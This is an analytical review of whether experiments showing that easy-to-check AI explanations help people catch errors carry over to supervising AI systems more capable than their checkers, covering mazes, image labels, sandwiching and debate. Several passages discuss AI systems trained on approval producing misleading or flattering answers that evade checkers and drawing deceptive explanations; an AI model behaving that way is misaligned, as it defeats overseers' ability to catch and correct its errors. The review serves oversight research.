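# Whether findings on cheap-to-verify explanations carry over to overseeing AI systems more capable than their checkers

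## What would have to carry over, and to what?

AI systems can often explain their answers. Researchers in human–computer interaction have long tested whether these explanations help people notice when the system is wrong. In a few experiments they did, most clearly when the explanation made the answer easy to check, as a drawn path does for a maze. AI safety researchers are interested in this finding because they want people to be able to supervise AI systems that outperform them. But the finding may not apply there, because checking is much harder when the system may know more than even an expert checker and the available material may not show which answer is right.

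### The standard experiment

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe the usual procedure. An AI system makes a recommendation on one instance of a task, with or without an explanation, and a person then makes the final decision using the task itself, the recommendation and any explanation. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers whose participants diagnosed diseases, spotted fake hotel reviews, priced apartments or predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Researchers typically compare participants who see only the system's answer with participants who also see an explanation. They can score the decisions because they have the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each instance.

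What an experiment can show depends partly on its design. Participants may see the AI's advice immediately, or they may answer first and then get a chance to revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used the answer-first design, which lets researchers distinguish people whom the advice persuaded from people who already agreed with it. Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI system, which gives researchers control over the errors that participants see. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so most of this evidence concerns people without special training in the task.

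Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is the simplest measure, but it can mislead. If a system is right on 90 questions out of 100, a participant who accepts every answer scores 90 percent without checking anything. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the percentage of the system's wrong answers that a person accepts, so the participant who accepts everything has an overreliance of 100 percent. Researchers also have to watch for underreliance, which means rejecting a correct answer, because a participant who rejects everything never overrelies. They have to account for guessing too, since a person who guesses at random will agree with half of the system's wrong answers on yes-or-no questions and a quarter on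 questions with four options.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued for a stricter test called complementary performance, which requires a person and an AI system together to do better than either alone. If the system alone beats the team, removing the person would improve the decisions. For their experiments, they chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as an average participant, so that each might correct the other's mistakes and copying the system was unlikely to be the best policy.

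Fok and Weld illustrate the value of checking with an invented AI system that labels only 10 percent of images correctly, but whose explanations let a person tell perfectly whether each label is right. The person accepts the correct labels and labels the remaining images alone. If the system's accuracy is *a* and the person's is *h*, and the person is just as accurate on the images the system gets wrong, the team's accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. With this system, a person who is 80 percent accurate alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent, and one who is 50 percent accurate alone reaches 55 percent.

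The same formula applies when the task is too hard for the checker. As *h* falls toward zero, the team's accuracy falls toward *a*, the accuracy of the system alone. Even perfect checking then adds almost no correct answers. But it still lets the person identify which answers to reject, and that may be most of what matters when supervising a powerful system.

### Kinds of explanation

Four kinds of explanation come up repeatedly. Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the system, such as the words in a beer review that pushed it toward "positive". Similar examples are earlier cases that resemble the present one. Written reasons are arguments for the answer in ordinary language, such as a justification for one option in a logic question. Quoted evidence is a passage from a source, which the person can use to draw their own conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity*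 (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of help on people fact-checking AI-written sentences.

An explanation can help a person understand how the system reached its answer, or it can help them verify whether that answer is correct. Explanations of the same form can do either. Fok and Weld compare two highlighted passages. One, from a trusted reference text, gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace, which settles where he was born. The other is praise from the start of a film review. It may faithfully show why the system answered "positive", but the answer is still wrong because the reviewer turns against the film further down. Of the two, only the Einstein passage is a cheap-to-verify explanation, meaning one that makes checking an answer much less work than finding it unaided.

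### Scalable oversight

Developers use human judgments to train, evaluate and monitor AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. Jain and colleagues warn that once a model's abilities exceed the raters' ability to judge, unreliable feedback can reward behavior that only looks good, including misleading information and flattery. A missed error therefore matters more in training than in the standard experiment, where accepting a wrong answer is a single bad decision, because a rater who accepts one helps make similar answers more likely.

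AI systems already outperform their usual human checkers on some tasks. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was more accurate overall than a typical human rater. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Where an objective test exists, it can replace the human judge. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, rely on this when they let AI agents work on safety problems with public benchmarks. They contrast these with hard-to-supervise problems, where flawed human judgment can let an agent's errors through.

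Scalable oversight commonly refers to methods for people or weaker systems to supervise AI systems that exceed them at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes two meanings the term has carried. For Amodei and colleagues (2016), it meant making good use of limited human oversight. For Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), it meant supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. A developer could solve the first problem without solving the second, which is the one that puts the maze finding in doubt. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because it avoids the ambiguity.

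Much of this remains preparation, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. But the everyday version of the problem is familiar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the overseer of a deployed model as often being one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This is almost exactly the setup of the standard experiment, so it is tempting to apply the findings to oversight.

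These experiments resemble oversight less than they seem to. An experimenter knows the right answers and can tell participants afterwards how they did, while an overseer may never find out. Bansal and colleagues deliberately matched people and system in ability, but an overseer, by definition, faces a system that is better at the task. Some standard experiments come closer to oversight than others. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which AI emulates human judgment, such as recognizing objects in photographs, from tasks in which it may discover patterns that people miss, such as predicting reoffending. In discovery tasks, people have trouble telling a real but surprising pattern from an accident of the data, and an overseer would face much the same difficulty. But Lai and colleagues note that even these experiments seldom use experts as participants.

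### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is hard to study directly because researchers can't tell whether the oversight worked if nobody can tell whether the system's answer is right. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this problem, which Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. The less capable group supervises the model and tries to reproduce the judgments the more capable group would make.

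Bowman and colleagues developed this into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task and act in good faith, but they lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of the required skill and knowledge but cannot be relied on to apply it as asked. The experts can judge the result, but they take no part until the end. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had absorbed much medical research along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The challenge was for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from it without consulting a clinician or medical text. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only consistent answers, though Bowman and colleagues caution that this would not always work.

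The work proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model, or how they question it, until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then compare its behavior with that of a model they have carefully supervised in training. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The non-experts may not get expert help, because the design is meant to put them in the position of a future overseer who has no one to ask. The eventual aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

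Experiments follow the design loosely. In their own first experiment, Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and scored the answers against an existing answer key instead of calling in experts. One of their tasks used questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave participants five minutes. A time limit is a convenient way to turn a capable reader into a non-expert, but that reader lacks facts the model has seen, which is a different handicap from being unable to follow the reasoning. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, with people who have little software expertise supervising a model as it writes the requirements for a program.

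Cotra also considered models that surpass every human expert. Cotra was unsure what oversight would look like at that point, but started by assuming techniques that had worked in sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of still working, especially if they had succeeded in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. The assumption is a sensible bet, but every sandwiching experiment has a person or an answer key that can identify the right answer, and tasks beyond human expertise would have neither. A commenter on the proposal thought the most likely failure was a system that looks good to its supervisors without being good, and Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for.

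### The inference under examination

A person who takes the maze finding as good news for scalable oversight is relying on a chain of four claims:

1. Explanations help people catch errors when they make checking cheap.
2. Explanations can make checking cheap when the task is hard.
3. Explanations can make checking cheap when the checker could not have done the task at all.
4. Explanations still make checking cheap when training has optimized the system to convince the checker.

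The claim that easy checking helps has the best support. Fok and Weld reached it by sorting published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed experiments around the similar idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of just accepting the answer. If so, an explanation that makes checking easier should lead people to check more. Each of the other claims needs its own evidence.

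A large maze takes patience to solve, but even people who can't solve it quickly know what a path is and can see when a line crosses a wall. Checkers may lack this kind of knowledge when a task is beyond their ability. Fok and Weld note that verification requires a person to know enough about the task to recognize what a solution looks like. They find a similar condition in psychological research on group problem-solving, where members who cannot solve a problem must still know enough to recognize a correct proposal when someone else makes it. Some people can follow a proof line by line even though they could not have found it, but highlighting parts of the proof will not help people who cannot follow it.

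Optimization adds a difficulty even for a knowledgeable checker. In the maze experiments, the researchers generated the explanations, and every wrong answer came with a path that ran through a wall, so there was always a flaw to find. Training on human approval doesn't guarantee this. It rewards wrong answers that checkers fail to catch, and it would tend to remove the most noticeable flaws first.

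## Why did explanations help people catch errors in mazes and image labels?

Most early experiments on AI explanations found that they left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that researchers had mostly tested explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. For example, reading a written argument for an answer about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage. A list of ingredients does little to help someone estimate the calories in a photographed meal, because judging each ingredient is about as hard as judging the whole plate. To test their suspicion, Vasconcelos and colleagues needed a task they could make much harder while keeping the explanation easy to follow.

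### The maze experiments

The researchers chose mazes with one starting point and four exits, only one of which a person could reach without crossing a wall. The mazes were 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 cells. Six online workers first tried the mazes without help. The researchers kept a small maze only if all six workers solved it, and a medium or large one only if at least one failed.

The AI system was a simulation that gave the right exit exactly 80 percent of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5 percent of the time, so copying the system offered no obvious advantage. Participants practiced first alone and then with the system. They learned whether they had been right after each practice maze, but not during the test. People assigned to small and medium mazes did 30, including six on which the system was wrong. The large mazes took so long that the researchers halved the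 number to 15, which left each participant only three wrong answers to catch.

In the first of five studies, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw a path to it drawn on the maze. Among people without the path, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones. Drawing the path made no detectable difference in small mazes and clearly reduced overreliance in the largest ones. The researchers had predicted that it would also help in medium mazes, but that result was inconclusive because the estimate leaned toward a benefit while the range of plausible values included zero.

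Participants who were shown drawn paths also gave more correct final answers in the large mazes, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned. Rejecting a wrong answer does not by itself identify the right one. A participant who sees the path run through a wall has ruled out one of the four exits, and a guess among the remaining three will be right a third of the time.

In the second study, 170 new participants received the route as a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right". The list describes the same route as the drawing, but the reader has to trace it through the maze step by step. In both medium and large mazes, people with written directions overrelied more than people with drawn paths, and about as much as people with no explanation. So an explanation can contain everything a person needs to catch an error and still not help if it takes too much work to use.

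The third study made the errors as obvious as possible. Sixteen people saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall, and another 15 saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall. Overreliance in the blue-path group was 0 percent. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that people are unlikely to agree with an AI system once they know it is wrong, but they describe the study as exploratory, and the group was small. If one person in ten were prone to accepting such answers, a random group of 15 would still include none of them about a fifth of the time. The stopped path did not clearly do better than the ordinary drawn path.

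The blue path also has a drawback as a model for supervising AI. To color it correctly, the software must first detect that the path crosses a wall, so it could reject the answer without a person's help.

The fourth study tested whether a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Its 114 participants worked on large mazes, earning $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They overrelied less when the bonus was higher. People who saw drawn paths again overrelied less than people who did not. This replication with new participants is probably the best reason to believe the main result.

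The last study measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the suggested exit for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for less. The lower offer began at 50 credits and changed after each choice, moving toward the amount at which the person would find the two options equally good. On average, people gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path in a medium maze than in a small one. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits (roughly two cents) more for a drawn path than for written directions.

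In these studies, the path crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right, so tracing the path was a perfect test of the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues arranged this on purpose, so that faulty explanations would not confound the results, and they say that AI systems in practice do not provide such ideal explanations. Part of the guarantee comes from the maze itself. If only one exit is reachable, any complete path to a wrong exit must cross a wall. A written argument for a wrong diagnosis has no such constraint. A real system could also give the right exit with a path that crosses a wall, which could lead a person to reject a correct answer, but participants never saw this case.

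The researchers turned to mazes after two attempts with questions about Wikipedia text, where the easy version had one paragraph, the hard version had five, and the system highlighted its answer in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They think this is because five paragraphs are still easy to skim, and in the second attempt at least 17 of the 57 people who had the hard version without highlights reported skimming, scanning or searching. This explanation fits their theory, although they came up with it after seeing the results. It also suggests that checking an answer has to be much easier than doing the task before an explanation visibly helps. They also report that small interface changes, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, affected the results in pilot tests.

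### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues take from behavioral economics the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the alternatives, and they state it only in words. As a simplification, checking pays when

*R* × *p* × *q* > *c*

where *R* is the reward for a correct answer, *p* is the chance that the system is wrong, *q* is the chance that a person who checks a wrong answer then gets it right, and *c* is the effort of checking, expressed in money. The left side is what a check is worth on average, since checking improves the result only if the system was wrong and the person manages to correct it.

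Suppose checking always leads to the right answer, so *q* is 1. With a bonus of $0.50 and a system that is wrong 20 percent of the time, a check is worth $0.50 × 0.20, or 10 cents. The maze studies normally paid $4 for 20 minutes, which is 10 cents per half minute. Tracing a drawn path may well take less than half a minute, while solving a large maze from scratch probably takes more. With a bonus of $0.01, a check is worth a fifth of a cent, or less than a second's work.

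If the bonus stays at $0.50 while the system improves until it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, a check is worth half a cent, which pays for a second and a half of checking. The bonus would have to rise to $10 to make checking as worthwhile as it was before. An overseer may have far more than $10 at stake, but only if the people who bear the cost of an error also decide how carefully to check.

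The inequality explains the pattern across maze sizes. Without an explanation, checking an exit means solving the maze, so *c* grows with the size of the maze. With a drawn path, the checker only has to follow a line, which saves little work in a small maze and a lot in a large one. With written directions, the checker still has to do most of the work.

The inequality is too simple to describe how people really behave, though. Participants in the first three studies received no bonus, so if only money mattered, none of them should have checked anything. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, and many people presumably like to be right. Participants also didn't know *p*, because the researchers never told them how accurate the system was. And the inequality leaves out the risk that someone who checks will wrongly reject a correct answer, which mattered a good deal in the experiment with photographs.

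### Matched patches in photographs

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested whether people could catch mistakes in the labels of photographs from two collections, ImageNet and CUB. ImageNet covers 1,000 categories, many of them familiar animals and household objects. CUB shows 200 species of birds, which most people find much harder to tell apart.

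The researchers built image classifiers that label a new photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of labeled photographs. Their most helpful version first finds the 50 labeled photographs that look most like the new one overall. It then divides the new photograph into a 7×7 grid and matches each square to the corresponding region of each candidate. Each candidate's score comes from its five best matches among the squares the classifier treats as important. The classifier's answer is the most common label among the 20 highest-scoring candidates. Users see up to five of the photographs that support this label, with boxes around the matching patches, so they can compare, for instance, the unknown bird's beak with a known bird's.

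The study had 709 lay users, with about 60 people for each type of explanation on each collection. Each person judged 30 photographs. For each photograph, they saw the system's label, its confidence and, except in one group, an explanation, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. The researchers drew equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly labeled photographs, so a person who guessed would be right half the time. Before each question, users saw a few sample photographs of the category the system had named.

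On the bird photographs, users who saw matched patches did best:

| What users saw with the label | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 41.2% | 89.9% | 65.5% |
| Confidence and similar photographs | 33.2% | 96.3% | 64.8% |
| Confidence and similar photographs with matched patches | 53.5% | 86.0% | 69.7% |

People were worse at catching errors when they saw similar photographs without boxes than when they saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the system picks photographs that look like the new one overall, whether or not the label is right. A user who sees five birds that look much like the one being labeled has little reason to reject the label.

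Users in different groups saw labels from different classifiers, so some of the differences in the table could come from the photographs and mistakes each group happened to get. Comparing results within one classifier avoids much of this problem. When the researchers kept the patch-matching classifier but hid the boxes, accuracy fell from 69.7 to 65.7 percent, so the boxes themselves seem to have helped.

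But even with the boxes, users accepted nearly half of the wrong labels. They also became more willing to reject correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people rejected some labels because the boxes marked irrelevant background. This greater skepticism did little harm in the experiment, because half of the labels were wrong. On birds, the classifiers were actually right about 85 percent of the time. If users had accepted correct labels and rejected wrong ones at the same rates with that mix, those with matched patches would have been right 81 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for those who saw only the label and its confidence, and 85 percent for anyone who accepted every label. By this calculation, matched patches improve overall accuracy only when more than about a quarter of the labels are wrong. They may still be worth having where missing an error does much more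 harm than rejecting a correct label.

The explanations did not help on ImageNet. Users who saw only the label and the system's confidence were right 81.6 percent of the time, and no group with explanations reached 79 percent. Adding boxes to similar photographs made no significant difference. Explanations perhaps had little to add because most people already know what a toaster looks like.

Nguyen and colleagues also report complementary performance, which they achieved by accepting the system's answer whenever its confidence was above a threshold and having people judge only the remaining photographs. On ImageNet, this arrangement beat the system alone by 2.5 percentage points with both the matched-patch classifier and the classifier that gave no explanations, so the gain came from sending people the uncertain cases. On birds, the average gain across four classifiers was only 0.02 points.

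### Verification as the common factor

Fok and Weld give a more general account of why some explanations help and most do not. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For a single decision, they consider it far less important whether the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached that answer.

Their main evidence is a table with 29 entries, each for one task in a published study. For each task, they judged whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and system together did better than either alone. In 21 entries, neither was true. These include predictions about loans, reoffending and fake reviews, mostly with explanations that showed which features had influenced the system. The explanation enabled verification in five entries, and the team succeeded in all five. These five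 are the mazes, two sets of trivia or factual questions, and two experiments in which people could converse with the system, including the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

In the remaining three entries, the team beat both the person alone and the system alone, even though Fok and Weld judged that the explanation did not let people verify the system's answer. Two entries come from experiments by Bansal and colleagues on sentiment and logic questions, and the third is the image study. Fok and Weld mark all three with an asterisk because teams were just as able to beat both when people saw only the system's answer and confidence.

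So one of the two results that seem to show explanations exposing errors is open to dispute. The asterisk is fair for team accuracy, since the gain on ImageNet did not depend on explanations. But it does not apply to the finding that people rejected more wrong bird labels when they saw matched patches, and elsewhere in the same paper Fok and Weld cite the image study as a case in which explanations revealed errors. It is harder to say whether a matched patch counts as verification, but it looks more like a useful clue. It shows that two birds have similar markings on the same part of the body, but a user still has to know whether those markings distinguish the species. In the most common mistake with matched patches, 20 users accepted the label "loggerhead shrike" for a great grey shrike, which looks very similar.

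The table's close fit with the theory may partly reflect hindsight. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and the format alone didn't settle the classification, since written reasons appear among both the successes and the failures. Knowing that a team did well may make it easier to see how its explanation allowed checking. The table is still useful evidence that helpful explanations are rare. A stronger test would have people classify the explanations before seeing any results, or would vary the ease of verification directly, as the maze experiments did.

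In their model case, the maze, they compare a drawn path to a certificate, which in computer science is extra material that lets a weak checker confirm an answer by a routine procedure. Their example of a certificate is a coloring of the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points share a color. Finding such a coloring may take an enormous search, but a checker can confirm one by looking at each link to see that its two ends differ, so the work grows in proportion to the number of links. Checking a path through a maze likewise takes work in proportion to the path's length. The comparison is somewhat loose, since a computer can solve a maze quickly with a simple search, whereas nobody knows a fast general method for the coloring problem. But for a person looking at a 50×50 grid, tracing a path is enough easier than finding one for the comparison to be useful.

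A certificate of this kind can show that an answer is right, but not that it is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a system that answers yes or no to whether a maze has any valid path. A valid path proves that the answer is yes, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the answer is no, because a valid path may exist elsewhere. Participants in the maze experiments could ignore this problem because the simulated system drew a broken path only when its answer was wrong.

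A small change to the maze question could remove most of the benefit of an explanation. Suppose a maze has three reachable exits and the system has to identify the one nearest to the start. It picks one and draws a path to it. A person can easily confirm that the path crosses no walls, but to know whether this exit is the nearest, they would have to find the shortest routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing only this path would not lead to complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. They have not tested either prediction.

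Even three paths would be enough only if the person could trust that each was the shortest route to its exit. Comparing their lengths is easy, but a system that was mistaken, or trying to mislead, could draw an unnecessarily long route to the nearest exit. To rule this out, the person would have to search the maze again, because a drawn path shows only that a route exists, not that there is no shorter one. Many of the answers that people want from AI systems are also claims that something doesn't exist, such as a better treatment or a security flaw in a program.

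Fok and Weld think an explanation can help even when it allows only partial verification. They expect that a drawing of 90 percent of a path through a maze would still save enough work to be useful. No explanation can confirm in advance a prediction such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the facts of the case do not determine what will happen. Most everyday explanations can at best expose an obvious flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because systems often give wrong answers for plausible reasons, which leaves no obvious flaw to see. Systems also give right answers for bad reasons, and a person who rejects one of those answers makes the decision worse.

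### When harder decisions undo the benefit

In the maze experiments, explanations helped only when the task was hard. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite. Its 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI system suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it.

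The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI help. The difficulty score is 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8, where *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The score is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.5 when 60 percent choose the most popular answer, and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. It does not depend on whether the popular answer is correct.

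Zhang and colleagues focused on 14 biographies that the system had misclassified. One of the easiest described a woman who had a degree in elementary education and had begun teaching at an elementary school. The system called her a professor. The hardest described a movement therapist who had founded a center for children with learning difficulties. The system suggested psychologist, but the correct answer in the dataset was teacher. Each participant classified five of these 14 biographies with AI help, along with 14 that the system had classified correctly, and classified the other nine misclassified biographies without AI help.

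Overreliance rose steeply with difficulty. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that on the easiest biographies, typical participants agreed with the wrong suggestion about 21 percent of the time without highlights and 13 percent with them. On the hardest, the estimates were about 74 percent without highlights and 77 percent with them. The difference in the highlights' effect between easy and hard biographies was statistically significant (*p* = 0.039), but the effect within either group alone was not. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that highlights help less as decisions get harder, but only a hint that they eventually do harm.

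The 74 and 77 percent also overstate how far people followed the system, because some people would have made the same mistakes on hard cases without it. Among participants who had no AI help, about half chose the same wrong profession on the hardest biographies, compared with only about 4 percent on the easiest.

The two studies give opposite results partly because they made their tasks hard in different ways. A larger maze requires more searching, but it is still clear what a correct answer looks like. The extra searching raises the effort *c* in the inequality, and a drawn path brings it back down. A biography is harder when two professions both seem plausible and nothing in the text settles which is right, even though it is no longer and takes no more effort to read. That ambiguity lowers *q*, the chance that a person who checks will reach the right answer, and highlighting words does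 little to raise it.

Highlights can still help with an easy biography, because the reader already has an answer to compare them with. Someone who can see that the woman is a schoolteacher may notice that the system has relied on the wrong words. With the movement therapist, the reader has no firm answer, and a highlighted word such as "therapist" may make the wrong answer look better. But the study's title is too strong as a general rule. People in the large mazes verified answers they had not known beforehand, because they could check the path against the walls.

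Both the explanations and the difficulty differed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Zhang and colleagues tested only highlights that showed what had influenced the system, and they recommend explanations that include information from the subject itself, such as references to medical literature for doctors. In the movement therapist's case, the words of the biography alone probably can't provide an equivalent of the drawn path. A school's staff list would settle the question, but someone would have to supply that new information.

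## What changes when the system knows more than its checker?

In the maze experiments, tracing the path was a perfect test of the answer, but some of the features that made it so disappear when the AI system is more capable than the person checking it.

### Conditions behind the successes

| Condition | In the maze experiments | With a more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows enough to settle the answer | The whole maze is visible | Fails if sources are missing or the outcome lies in the future |
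| The checker knows what makes an answer valid | A path may not cross a wall | Fails if the checker cannot follow the reasoning |
| Errors are frequent | One answer in five was wrong | Fails on tasks the system does well |
| Person and AI are about equally accurate | 83.5% and 80% | Fails by definition |
| Nobody chose the explanation to persuade | Researchers drew the paths by a fixed rule | Fails if training rewards approval |
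| The task takes minutes | Up to 30 mazes fit in one short session | Fails for long projects |

The experiment with bird photographs met fewer of these conditions. The classifiers were probably better than lay users at naming species, and the users had to judge for themselves which markings mattered. This may partly explain why the users missed so many errors.

When a system knows more than its checker, only the condition of equal accuracy is certain to fail. For instance, the system can still err often on tasks at the edge of its ability. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3 percent of them correctly. But the researchers were looking for datasets that a screening model got less than 70 percent right, so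 the figure is weak evidence of how often such models err in ordinary use.

People also become worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the cost of keeping a checker working carefully grows without limit as the AI system improves. When the system is almost always right, careful and careless checkers hand in nearly the same answers, so their pay barely differs.

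Long tasks create separate problems for checkers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the step-by-step record of an AI agent that operates a computer missed small errors that greatly affected the result. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

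### Missing facts and missing ability

A checker can be at a disadvantage in two ways. In an information gap, the system has seen facts that the checker has not, as when a judge must answer a question about a passage without having read it. In a capability gap, both have the same facts, but the system can draw conclusions from them that the checker cannot, as when a judge has every line of a proof but cannot follow the argument.

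Researchers can create either gap, in information or in ability, using only AI models. In one setup in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), copies of the same model fill every role, but the judge can't see the relevant text, so the models differ only in information. In another, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argues before a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo.

An explanation can help more when the checker lacks information than when it lacks ability, because the system can show the missing passage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from an article the judges could not see. This check is easy, but a genuine quotation can still mislead if the next paragraph contradicts it. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the judges had the same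 material as the stronger models but were less able. Hearing two models argue for opposite answers made judges more accurate when they could not see the article, but gave them little or no advantage over answering alone when they had all the material.

Oversight experiments often simulate superior ability by hiding a text from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did this and lists it as a limitation, since the results may not extend to differences in reasoning skill. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) hid no text. Non-experts judged claims about 10 scientific and technological developments after a stronger AI model had argued about them. But much of the gap in that experiment was probably still a lack of information. For example, one topic depended on whether supersonic aircraft had ever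 existed, which is hard to judge only for someone who doesn't already know.

Mathematics has clearer examples of a capability gap. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) describes a calculus student who can state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it, and so may struggle to check an AI-written argument that relies on it. Showing the student the definition again won't help, though adding intermediate steps might. The paper argues that overseers need little competence when answers are easy to check, but full competence on the unfamiliar and open-ended problems for which AI is most useful. Requiring full competence is probably too strong, since following a proof can take less skill than finding it.

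Real oversight often involves both gaps. Someone supervising an AI agent that has worked through a large codebase has not read the code and may not be able to follow the agent's reasoning about it. An information gap can also be impossible to close in practice if reading the material would take a year.

### Recognizing a right answer

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human groups, where one member may have the right answer and the others have to decide whether to accept it. They call a task demonstrable when, as Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022) put it, a group will choose a correct response if any member prefers it. Fok and Weld list four conditions from the work of the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues:

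1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system, such as the rules of algebra.
2. The group has enough information to find a solution within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognize and accept a correct solution.
4. The member who has the solution also has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Puzzles such as Sudoku meet all four conditions, and one member with the right answer is enough for a group to solve them. Loan decisions are toward the other end of the scale, since they may have no solution to demonstrate.

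One person and one AI system can usually share a language, and the system can often supply missing information. It also has the ability and time to explain. Its motivation is less reliable if training has rewarded it for winning approval. Even then, a checker who reliably recognizes correct solutions is protected, because they will reject a persuasive wrong answer. Without this ability, a checker gains little from complete information and a patient explanation. The system can make recognition easier by finding a simpler solution, but the checker still needs some knowledge of their own.

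Trouche, Sander and Mercier found that people can be good at recognizing correct answers. They gave participants arguments against the answers they had chosen on problems with demonstrably correct solutions. Many participants switched to the correct answer and hardly any switched to an incorrect one. Differences in confidence did not explain who changed their mind.

On harder questions, people can overlook a correct answer even when it is shown to them. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from an AI model in random order, each with a short justification. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on a dataset about deceptive AI behavior and 16 percent on one about alignment and values. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time.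 The model's top-ranked wrong answers apparently looked best to the raters too.

Teams of AI models also lose correct answers in this way. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), three models worked together on questions about knowledge and logic. On average, the team produced at least one correct solution for 87.9 percent of the problems but chose a correct final answer for only 72.8 percent. Across eight benchmarks, teams tended to improve more over their strongest member where they were better at telling correct reasoning from incorrect (a rank correlation of 0.90). Eight benchmarks is a small sample, and the checkers were teammates rather than weaker overseers. A weaker overseer would probably lose more of the correct solutions.

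### When checking improves accuracy

The earlier formula for team accuracy assumed perfect checking. A more general model can show what happens when checking is imperfect. Its numbers are illustrative. As before, *a* is the AI system's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy working alone. The person accepts a share *c* of the system's correct answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, and redoes every rejected answer without help. The team's accuracy is then

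*ac* + *a*(1 − *c*)*h* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*h*

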